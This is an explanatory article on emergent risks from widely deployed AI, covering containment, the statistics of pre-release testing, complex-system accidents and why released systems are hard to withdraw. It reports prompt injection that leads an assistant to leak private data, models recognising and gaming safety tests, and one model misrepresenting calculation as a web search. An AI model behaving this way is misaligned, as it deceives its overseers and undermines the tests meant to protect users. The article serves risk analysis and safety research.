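# Emergent risks from widely deployed AI systems: what the concept means, why containment may fail, and the evidence

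## What "emergent", "deployed" and "contained" mean

An emergent risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility of a harm that nobody designed into a system or predicted from its parts. Such a harm can come from how a model learned, how several systems interact, or the combined effect of many people using the same product. The worry is greatest for systems already in wide use. Tests before release may miss the harm, it may reach many people before anyone notices, and by then it may be too late or too expensive to reverse.

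The leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network uses a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program, rather than a person, adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the outputs score well on a simple objective, typically predicting the next fragment of text. Developers then refine the model by training it on smaller, chosen sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning, and by rewarding the outputs they prefer. The finished model can draft a contract or debug a program even though no engineer wrote out the steps, and people have to test it to find out what else it can do.

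People usually use a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

### Where emergence comes from

Training is the most familiar source of emergence. As developers add data, parameters and computing power, a model's average error on its training objective falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear suddenly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines emergent capabilities as those that arise unexpectedly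 in training and are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup".

Not everyone accepts that abilities emerge suddenly. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points to critics who doubt that emergence is a fundamental property of larger models, and to others who find the concept poorly defined. The dispute matters less for questions of risk, because a skill that grew gradually while nobody was measuring it will surprise its developer just as much as one that appeared suddenly.

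Training can also produce unplanned behavior, because its objective captures only part of what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues observe that the aim of predicting the next word overlaps only partly with the aim of giving accurate and helpful answers.

A second source of emergent risk is interaction between systems that may each behave well alone. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes financial firms whose models learned from similar data. In a period of stress, the models react alike, so the firms make similar trades and prices swing further than any one firm's model would have pushed them. Testing a single model would not reveal the problem, because it comes from the models' similarity. Agents add to this risk because they can adapt to one another's behaviour.

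New effects can also emerge when very large numbers of people use a model. Hacker and colleagues argue that if one widely used language model has a slight bias, the same bias turns up in hiring, lending and the moderation of online posts, and the errors no longer cancel out as those of many different human clerks might. People also do things with a model that its makers never thought of. For example, users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step could markedly improve its answers. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" before some of its abilities come to light.

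### Emergent risk and emerging risk

Official documents use both terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. One section, *Framing Risk* (2023), says that organisations will manage risk better by "identifying and tracking emergent risks" and considering ways to measure them. It defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, but it doesn't define "emergent risks".

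That formula is hard to apply to emergent risk, because nobody can put a probability on an event that nobody has yet described. NIST comes close to acknowledging this when it warns that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. It adds that some risks are latent early in a system's life and grow as the system changes, and that laboratory measurements may differ from what emerges in real use.

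Bengio and colleagues write instead about "emerging risks", by which they mean "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". This definition includes risks that people expected. Their list includes help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of jobs. People foresaw all of these, and developers test for some of them before every major release. These emerging risks are emergent only to the extent that they take a form nobody expected.

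Emergent flaws can also appear in models that are no longer at the frontier. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction in a way nobody had documented. The flaw was harmless as far as anyone knows, but it was emergent in the full sense. Writers don't distinguish "emergent" from "emerging" very carefully. "Frontier AI Regulation", by Anderljung and colleagues, uses "emerging risks" in its subtitle, although its first theme is unexpected capabilities.

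Whether a harm is emergent also depends on who knew about it. An outside researcher may have described in print a harm that the company's own tests never looked for. The practical question is whether testing caught the harm before release, regardless of whether anyone had imagined it.

### Forms of deployment

A model is deployed when it is put to use, whether by the public, by selected customers or inside the company that built it. The form of deployment strongly affects what the developer can do afterwards.

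A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Customers reach it through an app, or through a programming interface that lets their own software send requests. The provider can monitor the traffic, change the model quickly or switch it off. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which may give the model abilities the provider did not test.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, copy and alter, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because developers usually withhold the training data and training code. Open release lets researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars study a strong model, speakers of less common languages adapt one, and clinics run one without sending patients' records to anyone else. It also lets users remove the safeguards, and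 the developer can't see what they do with the model afterward.

Internal deployment is the least visible form. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell, and outsiders know little about how the companies use them. An internal model has few users, but this may not limit the harm it can do, because those users build the next models.

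ChatGPT shows how large a hosted service can become. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed one billion active users and two million businesses. By the end of September, OpenAI's Japanese recap of its developer conference, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), put the user total at 1.2 billion. In December, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February. At that scale, a fault that affects one in 100,000 weekly users affects 12,000 people a week.

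### Four meanings of containment

People who talk about "containing" AI can mean quite different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Containment can mean isolating a system while it is being tested. Developers run the model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems, for example by blocking access to the internet or most of the file system. Some operators also keep agents in sandboxes after release. This works only up to a point, because an agent that books flights or repairs a live website has to be able to act outside the sandbox.

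Another is limiting what a live model does. Providers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, log activity and flag anything unusual. They can also require a person to approve risky actions. Bengio and colleagues see two weaknesses in human approval: nobody can review every reply in a chat service with millions of users, and reviewers tend to trust the machine too much. The usual advice is therefore to combine several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses.

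Containment can also mean withdrawing a released model, either by removing it from use or by replacing it with an earlier version. NIST says that where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe ..." until someone can manage the risk. How a model is withdrawn matters because a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and withdrawing or even repairing one disrupts the work of people who had no complaint about it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fully withdraw it, because the developer cannot recall copies that others hold.

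The last meaning of containment is halting effects already under way. Switching off a model does not remove code that programmers have installed from it, reverse a bank's decision to refuse loans on its advice, or correct false stories that readers have believed. If the model has started other automated systems, they keep running too. Whether such effects can be halted depends hardly at all on the form of deployment, but on the kind of effect and whether anyone kept a record good enough to trace it.

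The most extreme case is what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They distinguish a passive version, in which no system resists control. Containment would still fail in that case, even with working off switches, because people would have come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct events.

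### An early statement of the concern

*Frontier AI Regulation* came closest among early papers to setting out the whole concern in one place. Its 24 authors worked at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though not every author endorsed every claim. They defined "frontier AI models" as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They wanted governments to set safety standards for these models and perhaps license them, and they based their case on three problems.

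The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both in development and after release. A general model might do too many different tasks for anyone to test them all. After release, customers fine-tune the model, users find better ways to prompt it, and engineers connect it to calculators, search engines and other programs. The resulting system can do things the model could not do when it was tested.

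The deployment safety problem is that a developer who knows about a danger may still fail to prevent it. Engineers cannot yet specify exactly what they want from a model and guarantee that they get it. Attackers write prompts that make a model break its rules, which practitioners call jailbreaking. They also hide instructions in ordinary material, such as an innocent-looking email with text that can lead an AI assistant to send the recipient's private data elsewhere. Often the harm is not visible in the request, because the same copywriting skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

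The proliferation problem arises because advanced models cost far more to create than to run. In 2023, creating one cost tens of millions of dollars. Far more people could therefore misuse such a model than could build one, if they got hold of it through open release, reproduction or theft. Anderljung and colleagues collected five cases to show how quickly models can spread in these ways.

| Original model | What others did | Time taken |
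|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces (NVIDIA) | Put its invented faces on websites and fake social media accounts after its open release | Immediate |
| LLaMA, a language model (Meta) | Posted online the weights that Meta had shared with approved researchers | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Built Alpaca, an attempt to recreate it, for under $600 | About 3 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Developed Gopher, a rival that did better on many tests | About 7 months |
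| AlphaFold 2, a predictor of protein structures (DeepMind) | Reproduced it and released the result openly as OpenFold | About 2 years |

The paper warns that these cases may not be typical and that some did no harm. They also differ in kind. Meta lost control of LLaMA when the leak put copies beyond its reach. A competitor built Gopher, so OpenAI could have deleted GPT-3 without affecting it. In cases like this, a company keeps control of its own model, but that does little to contain the ability because others now have it too.

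Each problem makes the others worse. Developers can only guess broadly at safeguards for dangers they do not know about. If a developer releases a model without noticing a dangerous ability, criminals or hostile governments may already have the model by the time somebody discovers the ability. Schuett later discussed all three problems and added two that concern people more than machines: frontier risks are inherently hard to assess, and companies do not seem to follow other industries' best practices for governing risk.

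The paper focuses on individual models with dangerous abilities, and many of its examples require a malicious user. It mostly leaves aside harm without a culprit, such as models herding in a market or a mild bias repeated across thousands of employers.

### Systemic risk

The term "systemic risk", already used in finance, covers part of what is missing. A much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott describes it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to the failure of single parts. The standard example is the bank runs of the 1930s, when local bank failures set off others across the whole financial system.

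Hacker and colleagues compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems and found four recurring features. The harm is large in scale. It is collective, so adding up individual losses understates it. For example, when nobody trusts a hiring system, an institution has been damaged, in addition to any injury to applicants it treated unfairly. The harm may be irreversible. It also spreads through connections between parts, in cascades that are at least partly unpredictable.

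The list overlaps only partly with the three problems of Anderljung and colleagues. Proliferation is the spread of copies of a model or of its abilities, whereas a cascade is the spread of a failure, which can start from a single hosted model that never leaves its provider's computers. The systemic definitions include irreversibility explicitly, while the 2023 paper covers it only as a result of copying and theft. Surprise matters less in the systemic definitions, since a bank run that regulators have expected for months is still systemic.

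The law has made the term "systemic risk" less clear. The European Union's AI Act ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The EU's Digital Services Act focuses on reach instead, and places duties on platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU. Bengio and colleagues use the term in nearly the opposite sense to the AI Act, for risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations and society "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act's approach is wrong, since decades of work on finance traced systemic risk to interactions between components and not to the properties of one. Their objection is a good one, because a modest model deep inside critical infrastructure can fall below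 the computing threshold while a very large one that hardly anybody uses exceeds it.

### Surprise, spread and irreversibility

This concern combines three separate claims. Surprise is the claim that testing before release misses the harm. Spread is the claim that the harm reaches many people before anyone notices it. Irreversibility is the claim that nobody can then undo it without unacceptable consequences. That qualification is needed because a provider can nearly always switch off a hosted model, but doing so could harm the hospitals and businesses that depend on it.

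The full concern requires a single harm to be unexpected, widespread and irreversible. Models often surprising their developers and downloaded copies lasting forever don't meet that requirement if they happen in separate cases. The chance of all three together is the chance of surprise, times the chance of spread given surprise, times the chance of irreversibility given both. That product can be small even when each kind of trouble is common. However, the three are not independent, because a harm that no test looks for has more time to spread, and a harm that has spread widely is usually harder to undo.

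A hypothetical case shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. A provider updates its hosted chatbot, and the new version starts telling self-employed translators that a tax form due in April is due in June. No test covered the question, so the error is a surprise. A translator who knows the rules complains on the first morning. The provider restores the old version by lunchtime and writes to the forty people who had asked, all of whom still have weeks to file. The error has not spread, and nothing is irreversible. If the first complaint instead comes in May, thousands of translators have already missed the deadline. Restoring the old version does not help them, though the tax office could still waive the fines.

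## Theory: why testing before release can miss serious harms

In the example of the wrong tax date, no test caught the error because nobody thought to ask the question. There are three arguments that running more tests will not always solve this problem. Serious failures may be too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. Tests differ from real use, and some models can detect the difference. Systems with many interacting parts may also fail in combinations that nobody tried.

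### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and each test is an independent random draw from the conversations people will have with it. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If all n tests pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, because at any higher failure rate the chance of passing every test would be below 5%.

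Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and the upper bound on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications, or when they have not yet had a disaster themselves.

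By this rule, a developer who runs 10,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has one conversation a week, that rate could still mean up to 360,000 failures a week. To rule out more than one failure a week with the same confidence, the developer would need 3/n to be no more than one in 1.2 billion, which takes about 3.6 billion tests without a failure. That equals three weeks of all ChatGPT conversations under the same assumption, and people or software would have to check every answer.

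The figure of 360,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. People sometimes treat such limits as estimates. Guidance for drug companies, for example, uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in trials but patients reported later. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A developer also usually has evidence besides the test results. If an earlier version of the model has run for a year without a certain failure, and little has changed, that is good evidence about the new version.

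Still, a clean test record is weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a faulty model would pass every test. The table gives some of the results, along with how many failures each failure rate would produce in 1.2 billion conversations a week.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests all pass | Chance that 10,000 tests all pass | Chance that 100,000 tests all pass | Failures a week |
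|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 12 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% | 120,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 12,000 |

AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100. Kaur concludes that such tests are quite good at finding common failures but nearly useless for ruling out very rare ones.

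Real test sets also give less information than the same number of independent prompts would, because many of their prompts are rewordings of one another. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of rewordings and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

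The best reply to all this is that good testers don't sample at random. In red-teaming, they act as attackers and look for weak spots. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the question is whether a model's failure rate is one in 1,000 or half that, a failed campaign is as much evidence for the lower rate as about 4,400 clean random prompts. But to know the 90% and 10% figures, testers have to try the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results. Red-teamers also have to know roughly what they are looking for, so their skill is least useful against emergent harms.

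### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Another partial answer is to extrapolate from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's answers to the same question vary. A model asked the same forbidden question a thousand times may refuse 999 times and comply once. The paper calls the fraction of answers that comply, here 0.1%, the query's elicitation probability. A test that asks each question once and records a refusal does not measure this probability.

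Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and most of the danger comes from the few with the largest. As testers try more queries, the largest probability they find rises. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the largest elicitation probability among n queries, then −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten queries with the highest probabilities in a test and extend it to larger values of n.

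Suppose the worst of 100 queries works 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then −ln p, where p is the worst query's success rate, falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will work about 5% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw none work more than 1% of the time could therefore expect users who send 100,000 to find one that works about 13% of the time.

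The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is a good result, but a tenfold error is large if the forecast decides whether a model is released. Their tests also extended at most about a thousandfold beyond the sample, while going from 10,000 tests to 1.2 billion conversations is a 120,000-fold jump. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue that far, but nobody can check this before release.

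The forecast can also use the wrong line if a failure has its own rare trigger, separate from whatever causes the ordinary near misses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyses this case. If one conversation in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 tests will almost certainly contain none, whereas 1.2 billion conversations will contain about 1,200. The forecast is then based entirely on ordinary conversations. The string "solidgoldmagikarp" was probably a trigger like this for GPT-3, since near misses with ordinary words would have given no hint of it.

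Newer methods can measure rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collecting that version's harmful answers, and weighting them by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, the method can estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given query even when that probability is about one in 10,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one answer in ten passes the first threshold of severity, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, one in a million passes the sixth. They used this approach to study answers that run on far too long, with as few as 200 evaluations.

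All these methods require somebody to define the bad behaviour first, so you can't use them to plot the near misses of a harm you haven't thought of. Their results also depend on where the queries come from. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts artificially, so they warn that their probabilities are "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence".

### When tests do not resemble use

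The rule of three works only if the tests are drawn from the same population as real use. Otherwise, a clean test record sets no limit on failures after release. Kaur shows this with the example of a model that fails on only one kind of request. If that kind is almost absent from the tests but makes up nearly all of real use, the model will pass the tests and then fail nearly all the time.

So extreme a case is unlikely, but test prompts do differ from real queries. Kaur compared AdvBench and another collection of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and less than 0.06 against the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate, since the tests imitate attackers and the sample consisted of ordinary use. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the tests with.

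The way people use a model also changes after release, as they connect it to new tools and try new things. Developers could try to list possible uses beforehand, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not do this systematically for misuse, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by testing models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the earlier model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then counted the bad replies. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the predictions. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations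 across four releases.

The results were mostly encouraging. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The approach would also have caught the one new kind of misconduct the company found in that traffic, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic but presented the action as a search. Because the audit included an open-ended search for new problems, this is the best evidence that testers can sometimes find problems they did not foresee. But it is only one fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI ran the check after the fact.

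The worst prediction also concerned calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, a 21-fold error. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live service. Changes in what users asked mattered much less. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict users. But the four releases were all fairly similar models, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same result when a model gains major new abilities.

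Even with this method, OpenAI says it cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If each of 1.2 billion weekly conversations had only one message, a behaviour at that threshold would still occur 6,000 times a week.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing is also harder when a model can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each was a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as questions phrased like an exam.

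Other models can also tell tests from real conversations, though less reliably on more varied material. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 746 test and real conversations. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three American companies did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones within a few months.

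The evidence that models behave differently in tests is thinner than the evidence that they can recognise tests when asked, and it is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

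OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how six models, working as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six made good decisions less often in safety tests than in comparable real work, so a safety test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Telling the models that they were in a test had no significant effect, but telling them what the test was for did. Their results improved when the stated purpose was right and got worse when it was wrong.

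These results are compatible, since the models and tasks were different. But they pose a problem for developers, because the size and even the direction of the correction may change with each new model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises this gap in Anthropic's reporting. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, but gave little indication of whether this made the choices better or worse. Developers also can't settle the question by reading what a model writes about being tested, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges.

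If behaviour depends on recognition, the tests are no longer independent. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 10,000 tests, only about 100 show how it behaves when it takes a conversation to be real, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 3/100, or 3%, instead of 0.03%. If it recognises every test, the 10,000 results repeat a single observation and set no limit on its failures in real use. No model is known to be this consistent, but the example shows why adding more tests of the same kind may not help.

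### Accidents in complex systems

The arguments so far concern one model at a time. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader argument about whole systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That accident began when a relief valve stuck open. Operators could not work out what was happening inside the reactor, and part of the core melted.

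Perrow thought that interactive complexity and tight coupling together make such accidents inevitable in the long run. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can stay there for months. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. The accidents are "normal" in the sense that they result from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

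*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies this theory to AI. Adding AI components to a system, and giving them broader roles, makes the system harder to understand and so more prone to normal accidents. Reorganising the system does not easily solve this problem, because centralising control reduces complexity but tightens coupling, while decentralising does the reverse.

A shop might use several AI agents. One cuts the price of umbrellas to clear old stock, another forecasts rising demand from the jump in sales, and a third orders 40,000 more umbrellas overnight. Each agent did what it had been tested to do, but together they left the shop overstocked. Finding such problems before release requires testing combinations of components, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Running 10,000 tests on every group of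 three would take 11.4 million tests, and even if none failed, the true failure rate in each group could still be as high as 0.03%.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes their studies of the operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids. Some organisations run these complex, dangerous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. Their staff look hard for small failures, treat near misses as warnings and let the people who know most about a problem deal with it. Dietterich concludes that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as an organisation of this kind.

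Perrow did not think every disaster was a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl explosion to serious management failures. Better-run organisations might have avoided them. Even Three Mile Island could be explained this way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how staff at the plant handled years of minor faults with improvised workarounds, which eventually became standard practice.

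This points to a serious weakness in the theory, which is hard to falsify. It predicts that an accident will happen eventually but gives no date or rate, so no period without accidents can refute it. If an accident happens, an analyst can blame complexity or, if the evidence points to bad management, move the case to another category. The rival school has a similar problem when it counts an organisation as highly reliable only until its first disaster. One could test Perrow's idea by comparing accident rates in systems that are equally well run but differ in complexity and coupling. That would require agreed measures of management quality, complexity and coupling.

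For AI, both schools are more useful for guiding design than for forecasting. Perrow's theory gives reasons to build in delays and keep systems simple. The study of reliable organisations gives reasons to report near misses, though AI companies may find its lessons hard to apply. An aircraft carrier's crew can practise for years on much the same equipment, whereas the OpenAI study covered four releases in about eight months.

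Theory can therefore establish that surprises are possible even after careful testing, but not how often they occur. Ten thousand tests without a failure are consistent with 360,000 failures a week and also with none. Estimating the frequency requires records of actual failures, such as the incident reviews published in 2026. Counts of failures also don't measure harm. OpenAI's largest forecasting error concerned a model that pretended to search the web while doing arithmetic, and a failure a thousand times rarer could be far worse.

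## Theory: why a released system can be hard to stop or take back

The provider in the tax example restored its old chatbot by lunchtime, when only forty people had asked about the form. Other harms may be harder to stop. Use can grow faster than a company can respond, customers can come to depend on a faulty system, and people can hold copies that the developer cannot take back. There is also a mathematical proof that no general method of containment can exist, although it matters less in practice than the paper's title suggests.

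### How exposure grows

Exposure is the number of people a harmful system has reached by the time someone stops it. It depends on the detection time (from release until someone notices the harm) and the response time (from then until someone stops the system).

Suppose 10,000 people use a new product on the day of its release, the number doubles every week, and nobody leaves. After T weeks the product has reached 10,000 × 2<sup>T</sup> people. If the company notices a fault and stops the product after one week, it has reached 20,000 people. If the company takes five weeks, it has reached 320,000, or sixteen times as many, whether the extra four weeks went on failing to notice the fault or arguing about what to do. If the harm builds up with use, the delay increases it even more. Users will have spent about 14,400 person-weeks with the product after one week and 447,000 after five, which is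 31 times as many.

The product could not keep doubling its users every week for long. At that rate it would overtake ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users in 17 weeks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who think AI spreads slowly, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but then took about a year to reach 200 million. Since then, its user count has doubled about once a year on average. At that pace, the number of users grows by only about 5% during a four-week delay.

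A service that is already large can expose many people to a fault without growing any further. An update can reach all its users at once, unless the provider tries it on a small share of them first. If the update is faulty, the number of people exposed may be very large from the first day, and taking five weeks to respond instead of one allows five times as much use of the faulty version.

Fast growth also brings fast detection, which is the best reply to the argument from speed. Suppose one user in 10,000 reports a fault, and the company starts to respond once it has 20 reports. By then about 200,000 people have used the product, whether that took a month or four years. The growth rate matters only during the response. Each additional week doubles the number of people exposed if the product's use doubles weekly, but adds only about 1% if it doubles yearly.

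This works for harms that people can see and will report. But a job applicant rejected by a slightly biased model can't tell that the model was biased, and a user who enjoys flattering bad advice doesn't want to complain. Detection is also a problem with agents. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

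Companies can respond faster by automating their response. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, markets adopted new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends similar devices for AI. But somebody has to choose the trigger beforehand, which is easier for a falling share price than for a harm nobody has thought of.

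Even an instant response is too late if the harm is complete as soon as it happens. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the formula that banks use for expected losses on loans. They calculate the expected harm from an agent as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius". They prove that detection cannot substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible.

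Nagaraj and Lee's proof assumes that a reviewer cannot intercept the irreversible action, and this assumption largely determines their conclusion. A bank can hold a large transfer for a day so that someone can check it, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest designing systems whose actions people can reverse. The result does apply where people can neither intercept an action nor reverse it. For example, once an agent has published a hospital's patient records, nobody can make them private again.

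### Dependence and competition

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

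An insurer might hand its claims work to an AI model. In the first month it can easily go back, because the clerks who used to do the work are still employed there. Two years later the clerks have left, the claim forms exist only in a format designed for the model, and 3,000 claims arrive every day. If the insurer then discovers that the model underpays people who write poor English, it may well keep the model running while it looks for a fix. It could switch the model off at any time, but thousands of other customers would then wait months for their money.

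Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call severe cases of this kind "bounded loss of control". These events cause great damage, and people can contain them only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. They expect such events to become more likely as economic and strategic pressures push AI into government, defence and other high-stakes work.

Customers can reduce their dependence on one supplier by keeping a second, but this helps less if both suppliers build on the same underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents to a group does not reduce the risk from a fault they all share. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur.

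Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by preferring technologies and decisions that remain easy to correct. The insurer could keep a few clerks, store its forms in an ordinary format and practise running without the model for a day each quarter. All of this costs money, which is a reason to expect that many firms won't do it.

People can also change a technology long after they have come to depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and aviation. Regulation made these industries safer without closing them down, though some of the reforms came only after many people had died.

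Competition gives developers a further reason not to withdraw a model. Suppose a company would lose $40 million in sales by taking a model offline for four weeks to repair a fault. If it has no rivals, then on financial grounds alone it should withdraw the model whenever leaving the fault in place would cost it more than $40 million in fines, lawsuits and lost reputation. If a rival would permanently take customers worth another $60 million, that threshold rises to $100 million. A company that expects the fault to cost it $70 million would therefore withdraw the model if it had no rival but keep it running if it had one, even if the harm to the public came to $500 million. Withdrawing the model also wouldn't protect customers who switched to a rival's model with the same fault.

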